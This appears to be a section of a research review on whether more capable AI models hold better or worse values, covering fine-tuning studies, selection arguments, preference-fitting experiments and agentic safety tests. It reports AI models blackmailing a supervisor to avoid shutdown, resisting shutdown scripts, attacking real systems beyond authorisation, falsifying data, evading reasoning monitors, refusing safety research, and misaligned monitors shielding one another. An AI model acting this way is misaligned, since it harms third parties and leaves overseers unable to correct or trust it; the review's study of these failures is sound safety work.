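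Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the narrow task before they became worse in general. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early would have avoided this while keeping at least 90% of the skill. But training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models worse, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping that much of the skill. However, the test questions were about harm and safety, so they were much closer to what these models had learned.

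Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad conduct separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility towards humans. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 sets of examples, and left out test questions from the same field as the training. If a model misbehaves at a rate *r* before training and *r′* afterwards, its score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because the model has gone half of the way from where it started to always misbehaving. Models that learned from good answers to the same training questions scored close to zero.

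One model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.43 for deception but no more than 0.07 for any of the other seven kinds of conduct. Among pairs of fine-tuned models that did equally badly on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of conduct. Training on insecure code made the models more discriminatory, even though their rate of misaligned answers on those eight questions rounded to 0.00. Similarly, in Schreiber and Goldstein's results, only five of the 15 training runs that made a model misaligned or less truthful did both. A developer who taught a model to be honest therefore couldn't assume that it had also become kind.

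Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily fine-tuning made it behave badly. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict the correlation Schreiber and Goldstein found, which depends on models with more than 200 billion. The least affected model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed. That may be because its unusual design left much of it untouched by the fine-tuning, rather than because its values were especially robust.

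A model may also become misaligned by taking on a character it had already learned from human writing. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites findings that separately fine-tuned models develop similar patterns of activity linked to misconduct, and that altering these patterns changes what the models do. Choosing better text for the original training may not prevent the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study that tried four versions of that text, and the models became misaligned after fine-tuning in all four cases, including the one in which they had behaved best beforehand.

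Both good and bad conduct seem easy to reverse. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, and the results changed with seemingly minor features of the training data. This is encouraging for repairing models, and it also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that current models' apparent values are weakly held.

### Natural selection or domestication

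Processes other than training could also shape the goals of capable systems. According to Heylighen, living things have values because they must keep themselves alive. An animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, because it evolved to treat bitterness as a sign of poison. Language models don't have to maintain themselves, and they get their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen thinks they have no drive to survive or dominate.

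Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition could favor AI systems that behave harmfully. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, describes Hendrycks's paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* as an unusually clear account of how things could go wrong. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, pass on their traits, and have some traits that help them survive or reproduce. AI systems already differ from one another, new versions inherit much from old ones, and companies drop the versions that fail. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to whichever systems are most effective. A system that will break the law when it can get away with it has more options than one that never will, so it may win more often, even if no system wants to spread.

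Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection doesn't always produce selfishness. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but most are friendly because breeders decide which ones reproduce. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Unlike most animals, AI systems also don't evolve by small random changes within separate family lines, because engineers make large, deliberate changes and copy ideas from competitors.

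Boudry doesn't think market competition would change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights. Even hostile governments wouldn't want an AI that turned against its makers.

However, people who buy an AI mostly want it to serve them, not necessarily to care about everyone. Boudry admits that a country might want robots that kill its enemies, and some breeders want aggressive dogs. Airline passengers want safe planes because they would die in a crash, but an AI could benefit its owner while harming other people. Selection by customers might therefore produce obedient systems that aren't benevolent.

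Breeders can also select only for traits they can see. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that people "can act only on external and visible characters". A developer can easily get rid of a chatbot that insults its users, but not one that behaves well only while someone is watching. A more capable system would probably be better at hiding its bad behavior, which would make it even harder to remove.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures, and says the argument from instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions. That seems a fair comparison of the evidence, but human control over reproduction only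 removes the danger from natural selection. A system that people bred carefully could still resist shutdown to finish a task.

### How good monitoring has to be

Mohseni uses a simple model to work out when uncaring systems would take over a population of benevolent ones. It is separate from his model of bargaining between humans and AI. Each variant of an AI grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Benevolent variants leave people a share *x_a*, and misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

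$$\sigma q < x_a$$

that is, if they expect to lose less in penalties than benevolent variants give away.

Suppose benevolent variants leave a tenth of their resources to people. Misaligned variants leave nothing, but they are caught 40% of the time and lose half their resources when caught. A misaligned variant then keeps 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 of its resources on average, compared with 0.9 for a benevolent one, so it fails to spread. It would spread if monitors caught it less than 20% of the time. The more resources benevolent variants give up, the more often monitors have to catch misaligned ones. If benevolent variants left 30% to people, monitors would have to catch at least 60% of misaligned ones.

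Now suppose the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, and misaligned ones never report each other. If *z* is the misaligned share of the population and *q*₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is benevolent, the detection rate falls to *q*₀(1 − *z*). The tipping point is

$$z^\dagger = 1 - \frac{x_a}{\sigma q_0} = 1 - \frac{0.1}{0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.5$$

| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of being caught | Resources a misaligned variant keeps | Resources a benevolent variant keeps | Misaligned share then |
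|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 0.82 | 0.90 | falls |
| 30% | 28% | 0.86 | 0.90 | falls |
| 50% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 | stays the same |
| 70% | 12% | 0.94 | 0.90 | rises |

Misaligned variants die out below one half and take over above it, even though the individual systems have not changed. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

Selection could make more capable systems less benevolent on average, even if intelligence didn't change any system's values. For example, suppose benevolent systems give up 10% of their resources, while misaligned systems lose half of theirs if monitors catch them. If monitors caught 40% of weak misaligned systems but only 10% of strong ones, the weak ones would keep 80% of their resources on average and the strong ones 95%. Selection would then favor benevolent systems among the weak but misaligned systems among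 the strong. If inspection tools improved quickly enough to catch more than 20% of strong misaligned systems, selection would favor benevolent systems among the strong too.

One benevolent AI might not be enough to look after everyone. Mohseni finds that when several AI systems care about people, each would prefer another to provide people's resources, and those that do provide them grow more slowly. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to or below what people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

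All this assumes that systems spread faster when they keep more resources. At present, companies decide which models to copy, and hoarding resources doesn't usually get a model copied more. Mohseni counts it as a penalty when a developer retires a bad model or customers abandon it, so Boudry and Friederich's domestication is a case in his model where σ*q* is high.

### Goals that serve intelligence

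Some people expect competition to favour AI systems that value intelligence for its own sake. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, accepts that a superintelligent paperclip-maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But it argues that such a machine would probably not keep its goal while improving itself and competing with others. On this view, systems that value intelligence and keeping their options open will tend to beat those that value something as narrow as paperclips.

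On this argument, a narrow goal takes a lot of work to maintain. As a paperclip-maker learned more physics, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip in its new picture of the world, and reject changes to its own motives that would make it more competitive. The argument's analogy is human evolution, in which an urge to explore the next valley has grown into an interest in mapping the early universe.

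A paperclip-maker could also value intelligence as a means, so its disadvantage might be small, but even a small disadvantage matters if competition lasts long enough. Suppose two systems start at the same size, and the one that values intelligence for its own sake gains 1% on the paperclip-maker in each generation. After 1,000 generations, it would be about 21,000 times as large. But it would be only about 10% larger after 10 generations, and a paperclip-maker that had seized control by then could end the competition.

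The author calls this possibility the real crux. A system that had beaten all its rivals would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for new threats, but it could do all of that in order to make paperclips. With no rivals left, an inefficient goal might mean it made fewer paperclips, but wouldn't endanger it. A commenter raised a different objection, that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might outcompete very intelligent ones, much as ants thrive without being clever.

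The argument would be weaker if capable models kept pursuing their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changed, or if agents that pursued intelligence routinely lost to agents with narrow goals. Even if the argument is right, people would have little reason to feel safe. A system that pursued intelligence for its own sake would need energy and matter for computing, so it could have as much use for Earth's sunlight as a system built to make paperclips.

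## Whether larger models express better or worse values

Training and selection could make capable systems either better or worse, so researchers have tested models of different ability. The results depend on what a test measures. Some tests check whether a model knows what people consider right, and others have it say which of two outcomes it would prefer. A few give the model choices that have consequences, usually inside a game. Moral knowledge doesn't imply moral motivation, so tests of moral knowledge are weak evidence about benevolence.

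### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write test questions, then put them to models of different sizes and with different amounts of feedback training (rewards for preferred answers). Larger models more often expressed a wish to acquire resources and keep their goals. More feedback training made models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. The study measured only stated preferences, in models much weaker than today's, and the models may have been imitating what people write about AI.

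In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety tests measure anything besides capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. They then combined these into one capability score for each model, weighting the tests so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

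They compared this capability score with each safety test using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both measures and −1 if they rank in opposite orders. A negative number in the table means more capable models tended to behave worse.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
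| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | +0.33 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoids stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does little harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

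The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS is nearly another test of capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how models tend to behave. If so, the more capable models knew more about morality but behaved somewhat worse.

The evidence about behaviour is weaker than it appears from the coefficients. Spearman's correlation depends only on how the models rank, and their MACHIAVELLI scores differed little. The more capable models may therefore have done only slightly more harm, and the harm was to fictional characters.

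A more recent study measures how closely models agree with people about moral dilemmas. The Moral Machine is a set of cases in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the distance between a model's judgements and people's is roughly proportional to

$$N^{-0.10}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people's judgements, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Larger models therefore do better on this test, but the improvement is slow. The test also measures agreement with popular opinion about whom a car should hit, which isn't the same as wanting people to survive.

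### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied stated preferences in more detail. They asked 23 chat models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

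They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome *i* gets an average utility $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The model's chance of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

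Assigning utilities to outcomes explained the answers of more capable models better, with capability measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects. The largest models had circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller who drives between three cities forever, in less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. The utilities of more capable models were also more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text.

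Coherent preferences can be good or bad, so coherence alone doesn't show whether a model is benevolent. The results on particular values were mixed. More capable models had a stronger preference against outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, meaning power that depends on physical force. They had a moderate preference for other kinds of power, which didn't change with capability. They were also more opposed to having their values changed. When Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, larger models preferred smaller reversals to larger ones, although the researchers say this doesn't mean that present models actively resist such changes.

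Some of these trends could come from noise. Random error in a measure pulls its correlations towards zero. Suppose two models dislike coercive power equally, with a true correlation of −0.6, but half the variation in the weaker model's fitted utilities is random. Its measured correlation will be only about −0.42, so the stronger model will seem to dislike coercive power more. The same applies to the dislike of having values changed. But noise is probably not the whole explanation, because it would also have made the liking for non-coercive power seem to grow with capability, and that liking stayed about the same.

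### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known result is about how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued different lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people from group *X*:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Researchers calculated how many people from one group had the same utility to a model as one person from another. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. It also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

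The logarithm makes such ratios very sensitive to small differences. If *a* is 0.5 for both countries, a difference of 1.15 in *b* produces a ratio of ten to one, because 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15. The fitted utilities ran from about −3 to 3, so a difference of 1.15 is only about a fifth of the range.

Another problem is that the question presents each option as an observation about the world and asks which implied state of the world the model prefers. News that patients in a country have recovered also implies that they were ill, which might be more surprising in some countries than in others. A preference between two such pieces of news is therefore not quite a comparison between the lives involved.

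Asking a model to state a preference may also create that preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison between countries on two rating scales. The model again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

This seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. The forced choices are still some evidence of a bias, since a completely indifferent model should have shown no consistent ranking once the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. Feedback training could also have taught the model to declare all lives equal while leaving some bias in its other answers. But if the bias disappears when the model can decline to choose, it may have little effect on what the model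 does.

The exchange rates also describe a single model, so they can't tell us whether selfishness or unequal treatment grows with capability.

Developers can change these answers fairly easily. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger model played six citizens whose backgrounds came from American census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The test measured only stated preferences, and the citizens were simulated, but the result is further evidence that the values a model expresses depend heavily on how people train it.

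### Whether the answers survive a change of wording, order or task

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typos, with different option labels, and in the middle of long software engineering tasks. The utilities stayed much the same. The order of the options mattered more. When the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". The researchers interpret this as indifference, and found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit the models' choices much better.

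The order in which options are presented affects larger models' choices less than smaller models', but it still affects them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers from models' choices how much they would pay for certain features, found a bias towards one position in larger models. In smaller models, the bias was so strong that the researchers couldn't fit their statistical model.

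Changing the task affects a model's expressed preferences more than rewording the question does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered how it ranked countries in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10%.

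The models' broad priorities were stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between a model's rankings of 50 outcomes in two different tasks. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the ratio between two outcomes' utilities typically varied by a factor of about 2.5. (Such ratios can become enormous when one utility is close to zero, so the most extreme changes mean little.) When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three conditions.

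Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the most sensitive of the five models to the task, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend. But if more capable models do tend to be more sensitive to the task, a reassuring answer from one of them in one setting would be weaker evidence of how it would answer in another.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the claim that coherence grows with capability. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should choose a version at least as often as it chose the one below it. If it chose the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth only 48%, it failed that comparison. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4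 passed, with and without time to reason before answering.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model was the most coherent. The small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60%, slightly better than the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1%. The models rarely made mistakes when directly comparing two versions of the same outcome, so they could identify which version was better.

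However, a model can pass this test by ignoring the differences between versions. If it always chooses the other outcome, its score is zero for all seven versions, so it never falls. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed notably little between versions. The test is therefore good evidence that the largest models are far from perfectly coherent, but weaker evidence about which model is most coherent.

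### From what models say to what they do

If models don't act on the preferences they state, trends in those preferences matter less. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these questions were also hypothetical, so the result mainly shows that the models' answers to two kinds of hypothetical question agree.

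*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models and correctly predicted about 94% of their other choices. Even for the fairly small Qwen3.5-9B, the figure was 93.6%. But the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. If that gap holds generally, a well-fitting utility function is a poor guide to what a model is trying to achieve.

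Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested 11 models in a simulated survival game where a model could share resources, take more than it needed or use a forbidden resource that humans depended on. Some models behaved ethically, some exploited the humans, and others changed their behavior with the circumstances. Many behaved worse when resources were scarce. The study is evidence that models differ widely, but not that capability explains the differences, because it reports no relation between behavior and model size.

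### More capable models also receive more alignment training

Companies usually spend more on aligning their largest and newest models, which makes it hard to tell how capability alone affects a model's values. Suppose that greater capability lowers a model's score on some test of values by 5 points, while heavy alignment training raises it by 20. If most large models have had heavy alignment training and most small ones haven't, the large models will probably score higher on average.

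| | Score with light training | Score with heavy training | Share with heavy training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 50 | 70 | 20% | 54 |
| Large models | 45 | 65 | 80% | 61 |

In this invented example, the large models score 7 points higher than the small models on average, but 5 points lower when both have the same training. Myers and Everett similarly attribute the good conduct of today's capable models largely to safety training.

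Testing base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had alignment training, helps separate the effects of capability from those of training. Ren and colleagues found that capability was negatively correlated with avoiding sycophancy in both base models (−0.66) and chat models (−0.67). Alignment training therefore can't be the only reason that more capable models are more sycophantic. The comparisons in *Utility Engineering* used only chat models, so more capable models' stronger dislike of coercive power could come from capability, training or both.

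Ajayi and colleagues included one base model, GLM-4.5, which passed only 10.1% of comparisons, while the trained model without reasoning passed 79.5%. This gap is not a reliable measure of the effect of training, because the researchers scored the two models differently. For the base model, they used the probabilities it gave to each answer, so even a tiny dip between two versions counted as a failure. Overall, the base model's choices still closely followed the order of the versions.

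In the Moral Machine study, a model's release date didn't help predict its agreement with people once the researchers controlled for size and reasoning. If newer alignment methods had caused the improvement, we might expect newer models to agree with people more than older ones of the same size. But release date is a crude measure of alignment training, since models released on the same day can have had very different amounts of it.

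A model might also recognise that it is being tested and give the answers its developers want. More capable models are probably better at this, so their values could seem to improve when they had only become better at spotting tests. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared leading models with respondents to the World Values Survey. Most of the models came closest to a highly idealised set of values that fits only 10.5% of the people surveyed. Closed models, whose developers don't release them for others to run, were about twice as far from the human baseline as open ones. The models might produce this pattern because they are trying to make a good impression, or because training has successfully taught them socially approved values.

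The bad results are harder to explain by models recognizing that they are being tested. A model trying to impress its developers would have little reason to object to having its values changed, or to repeat a user's beliefs if it could tell it was being tested for sycophancy.

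## Whether harmful conduct rises with capability

A model that gives reassuring answers about its values may still do harm when it has tools and a task to finish. Researchers have therefore given models access to email accounts, code and computer networks, most of them simulated, and recorded what the models did. In 2026, some models also attacked real targets.

The rate at which models do harm depends on both their willingness and their ability. If a model attempts a harmful act in a fraction *a* of runs and succeeds in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the rate of completed harm is

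$$h = a \times s$$

A weak model can therefore seem harmless because it keeps failing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a hardened imitation of a company's network and told models to break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But all three models had orders to attack, so the difference between them was in ability. If they had attacked without orders, Sol would have looked much safer than the other two, even if it had been just as willing to attack.

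### Mistakes and misaligned goals

Harm can also come from a model that is merely erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of more capable models look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal or more like accidents. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

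Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

In tests of Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, the models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Errors were also more incoherent in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, although the two were about equally accurate.

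The effect of model size was less clear. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

A model can become more incoherent even as its bias and variance both fall, because incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. If a weak model has a squared bias of 40 and a variance of 20, and a strong one has 5 and 10, incoherence rises from 33% to 67% even though the strong model's total error is a quarter as large.

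This measure can be misleading when applied to harmful acts. Suppose we score a run as 1 if the model does something harmful and 0 if it doesn't, and it does harm in a fraction *p* of runs. The squared bias is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is *p*, so the incoherence is 1 − *p*. A model that does harm in 80% of runs is 20% incoherent, and one that does harm in 30% is 70% incoherent. Rare harm always looks incoherent by this measure, even if the model persistently pursues a bad plan whenever it adopts one.

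Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, and they think developers had trained the models towards roughly the right objective on those tasks. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. Russell and others fear that situation, and this study doesn't test it.

### Blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, is the best-known study that puts models in a situation where harming someone would help them. In its most famous scenario, as described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

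*AM-Bench* (2026) used scenarios of this kind to compare ten leading models. On average, Grok 4.20 misbehaved in 36.3% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 33.1%. OpenAI's models had moderately low rates. Gemini 3 Flash reached 54.6% when the scenario contained everything meant to provoke misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near zero, even though it reasoned fully about its situation in 99.8% of its responses. A model can therefore understand that it could gain from misconduct and still not engage in it. All the models had near-zero rates when the scenario contained neither a threat nor an opportunity.

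Capability may affect how models misbehave more than whether they do. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found that ten model variants misbehaved in between 22% and 98% of cases, with eight of them above 65%. The higher-performing variants often used roundabout methods that hid what they were doing. When the scenario threatened a model's survival, however, models tended to break the rules openly.

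*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) looked for the instrumental goals that Omohundro predicted, particularly in models trained by reinforcement learning. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself, which is a clear instrumental goal. But here too, the effects of training are hard to separate from those of capability.

Shutdown experiments first published in 2025 seem to support a link between capability and harmful conduct. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and went on to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

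But the researchers had told the models to solve the problems and hadn't told them to accept being shut down. Once they added that instruction, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% only when they said that this instruction took priority over every other.

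Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were still unclear. When they told three leading models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, the resistance disappeared. This happened even when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system, which should have made them resist more if they had been trying to survive.

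I think unclear instructions explain most of Palisade's result. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the remaining trouble came from one of the 13 models. The experiment still showed that a capable model may prioritize finishing its task over a request to stop.

### Attacks on real targets

In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system where the institute was testing models' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm, though they sometimes came close to doing so.

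In AISI's tests of seven models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two. These actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the other five models' 44 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because most of the activity came from one agent, which left instructions that later agents found and followed.

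AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in some other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

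Anthropic has described four more incidents, all in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. Each prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

Three of the models involved responded quite differently to evidence that their targets were real:

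- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence that it wasn't, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.
- **An unreleased research model**, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped as soon as it realised that it had broken into real systems. This may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns.
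- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

Mythos 5 and the research model had similar capability, so capability can't explain why one was more reckless. Anthropic looked for a cause in Mythos 5's training but couldn't find a single one. It found that its released models had become less prone over time to what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. More alignment training seemed to reduce such reasoning.

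The company then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. We would expect the newer models to do worse if capability by itself made models reckless.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

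### One model, better and worse

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as both more capable and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the published comparisons support this, but one of AISI's is evidence against it. In the table, lower numbers are better.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcomes in adversarial office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
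| Going beyond the authorised target in a hacking test | 48% | 0% |
| Serious misconduct flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing an attack on software outside the test's scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The second row comes from OpenAI's announcement of Astra, the fourth from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the last from AISI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports AISI's results. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers turned off, and everything in the test was simulated. GPT-5.5, an older model, never completed a supply chain attack.

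Ability could explain much of the difference between Sol and Astra in AISI's test. AISI would have found the same rates if both models had attempted an attack in 35% of runs, with hypothetical success rates per attempt of 18% for Sol and about 83% for Astra. But AISI also reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often in general, which suggests that the models may have differed in willingness too.

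In AISI results that OpenAI published with the release, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often tried to ask permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. But it sometimes treated an automatic reply as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic.

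Astra may also do better on tests for failures its developer already knows about. OpenAI modelled the test in the second row on the Hugging Face attack, and Astra scored perfectly. AISI based its test on a different kind of attack that models had recently made on real software projects, and Astra did worse on it than its predecessor. If training mainly removes known failures, a model could improve on most tests while still behaving badly in situations nobody has thought of. AISI calls finding such failures an urgent, unsolved problem.

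The coding result is also weaker because OpenAI judged misconduct from each model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there, and that in some tests it could evade monitoring when instructed to. But to explain the whole difference between Sol's 73 cases and Astra's 34, the monitor would have to miss more than half of the cases in Astra that it would have caught in Sol. That seems like a lot, and the large improvement in office tasks doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning in the same way.

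*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, but open refusal is much easier to deal with than secret sabotage. AISI later found no unprompted sabotage by Astra either.

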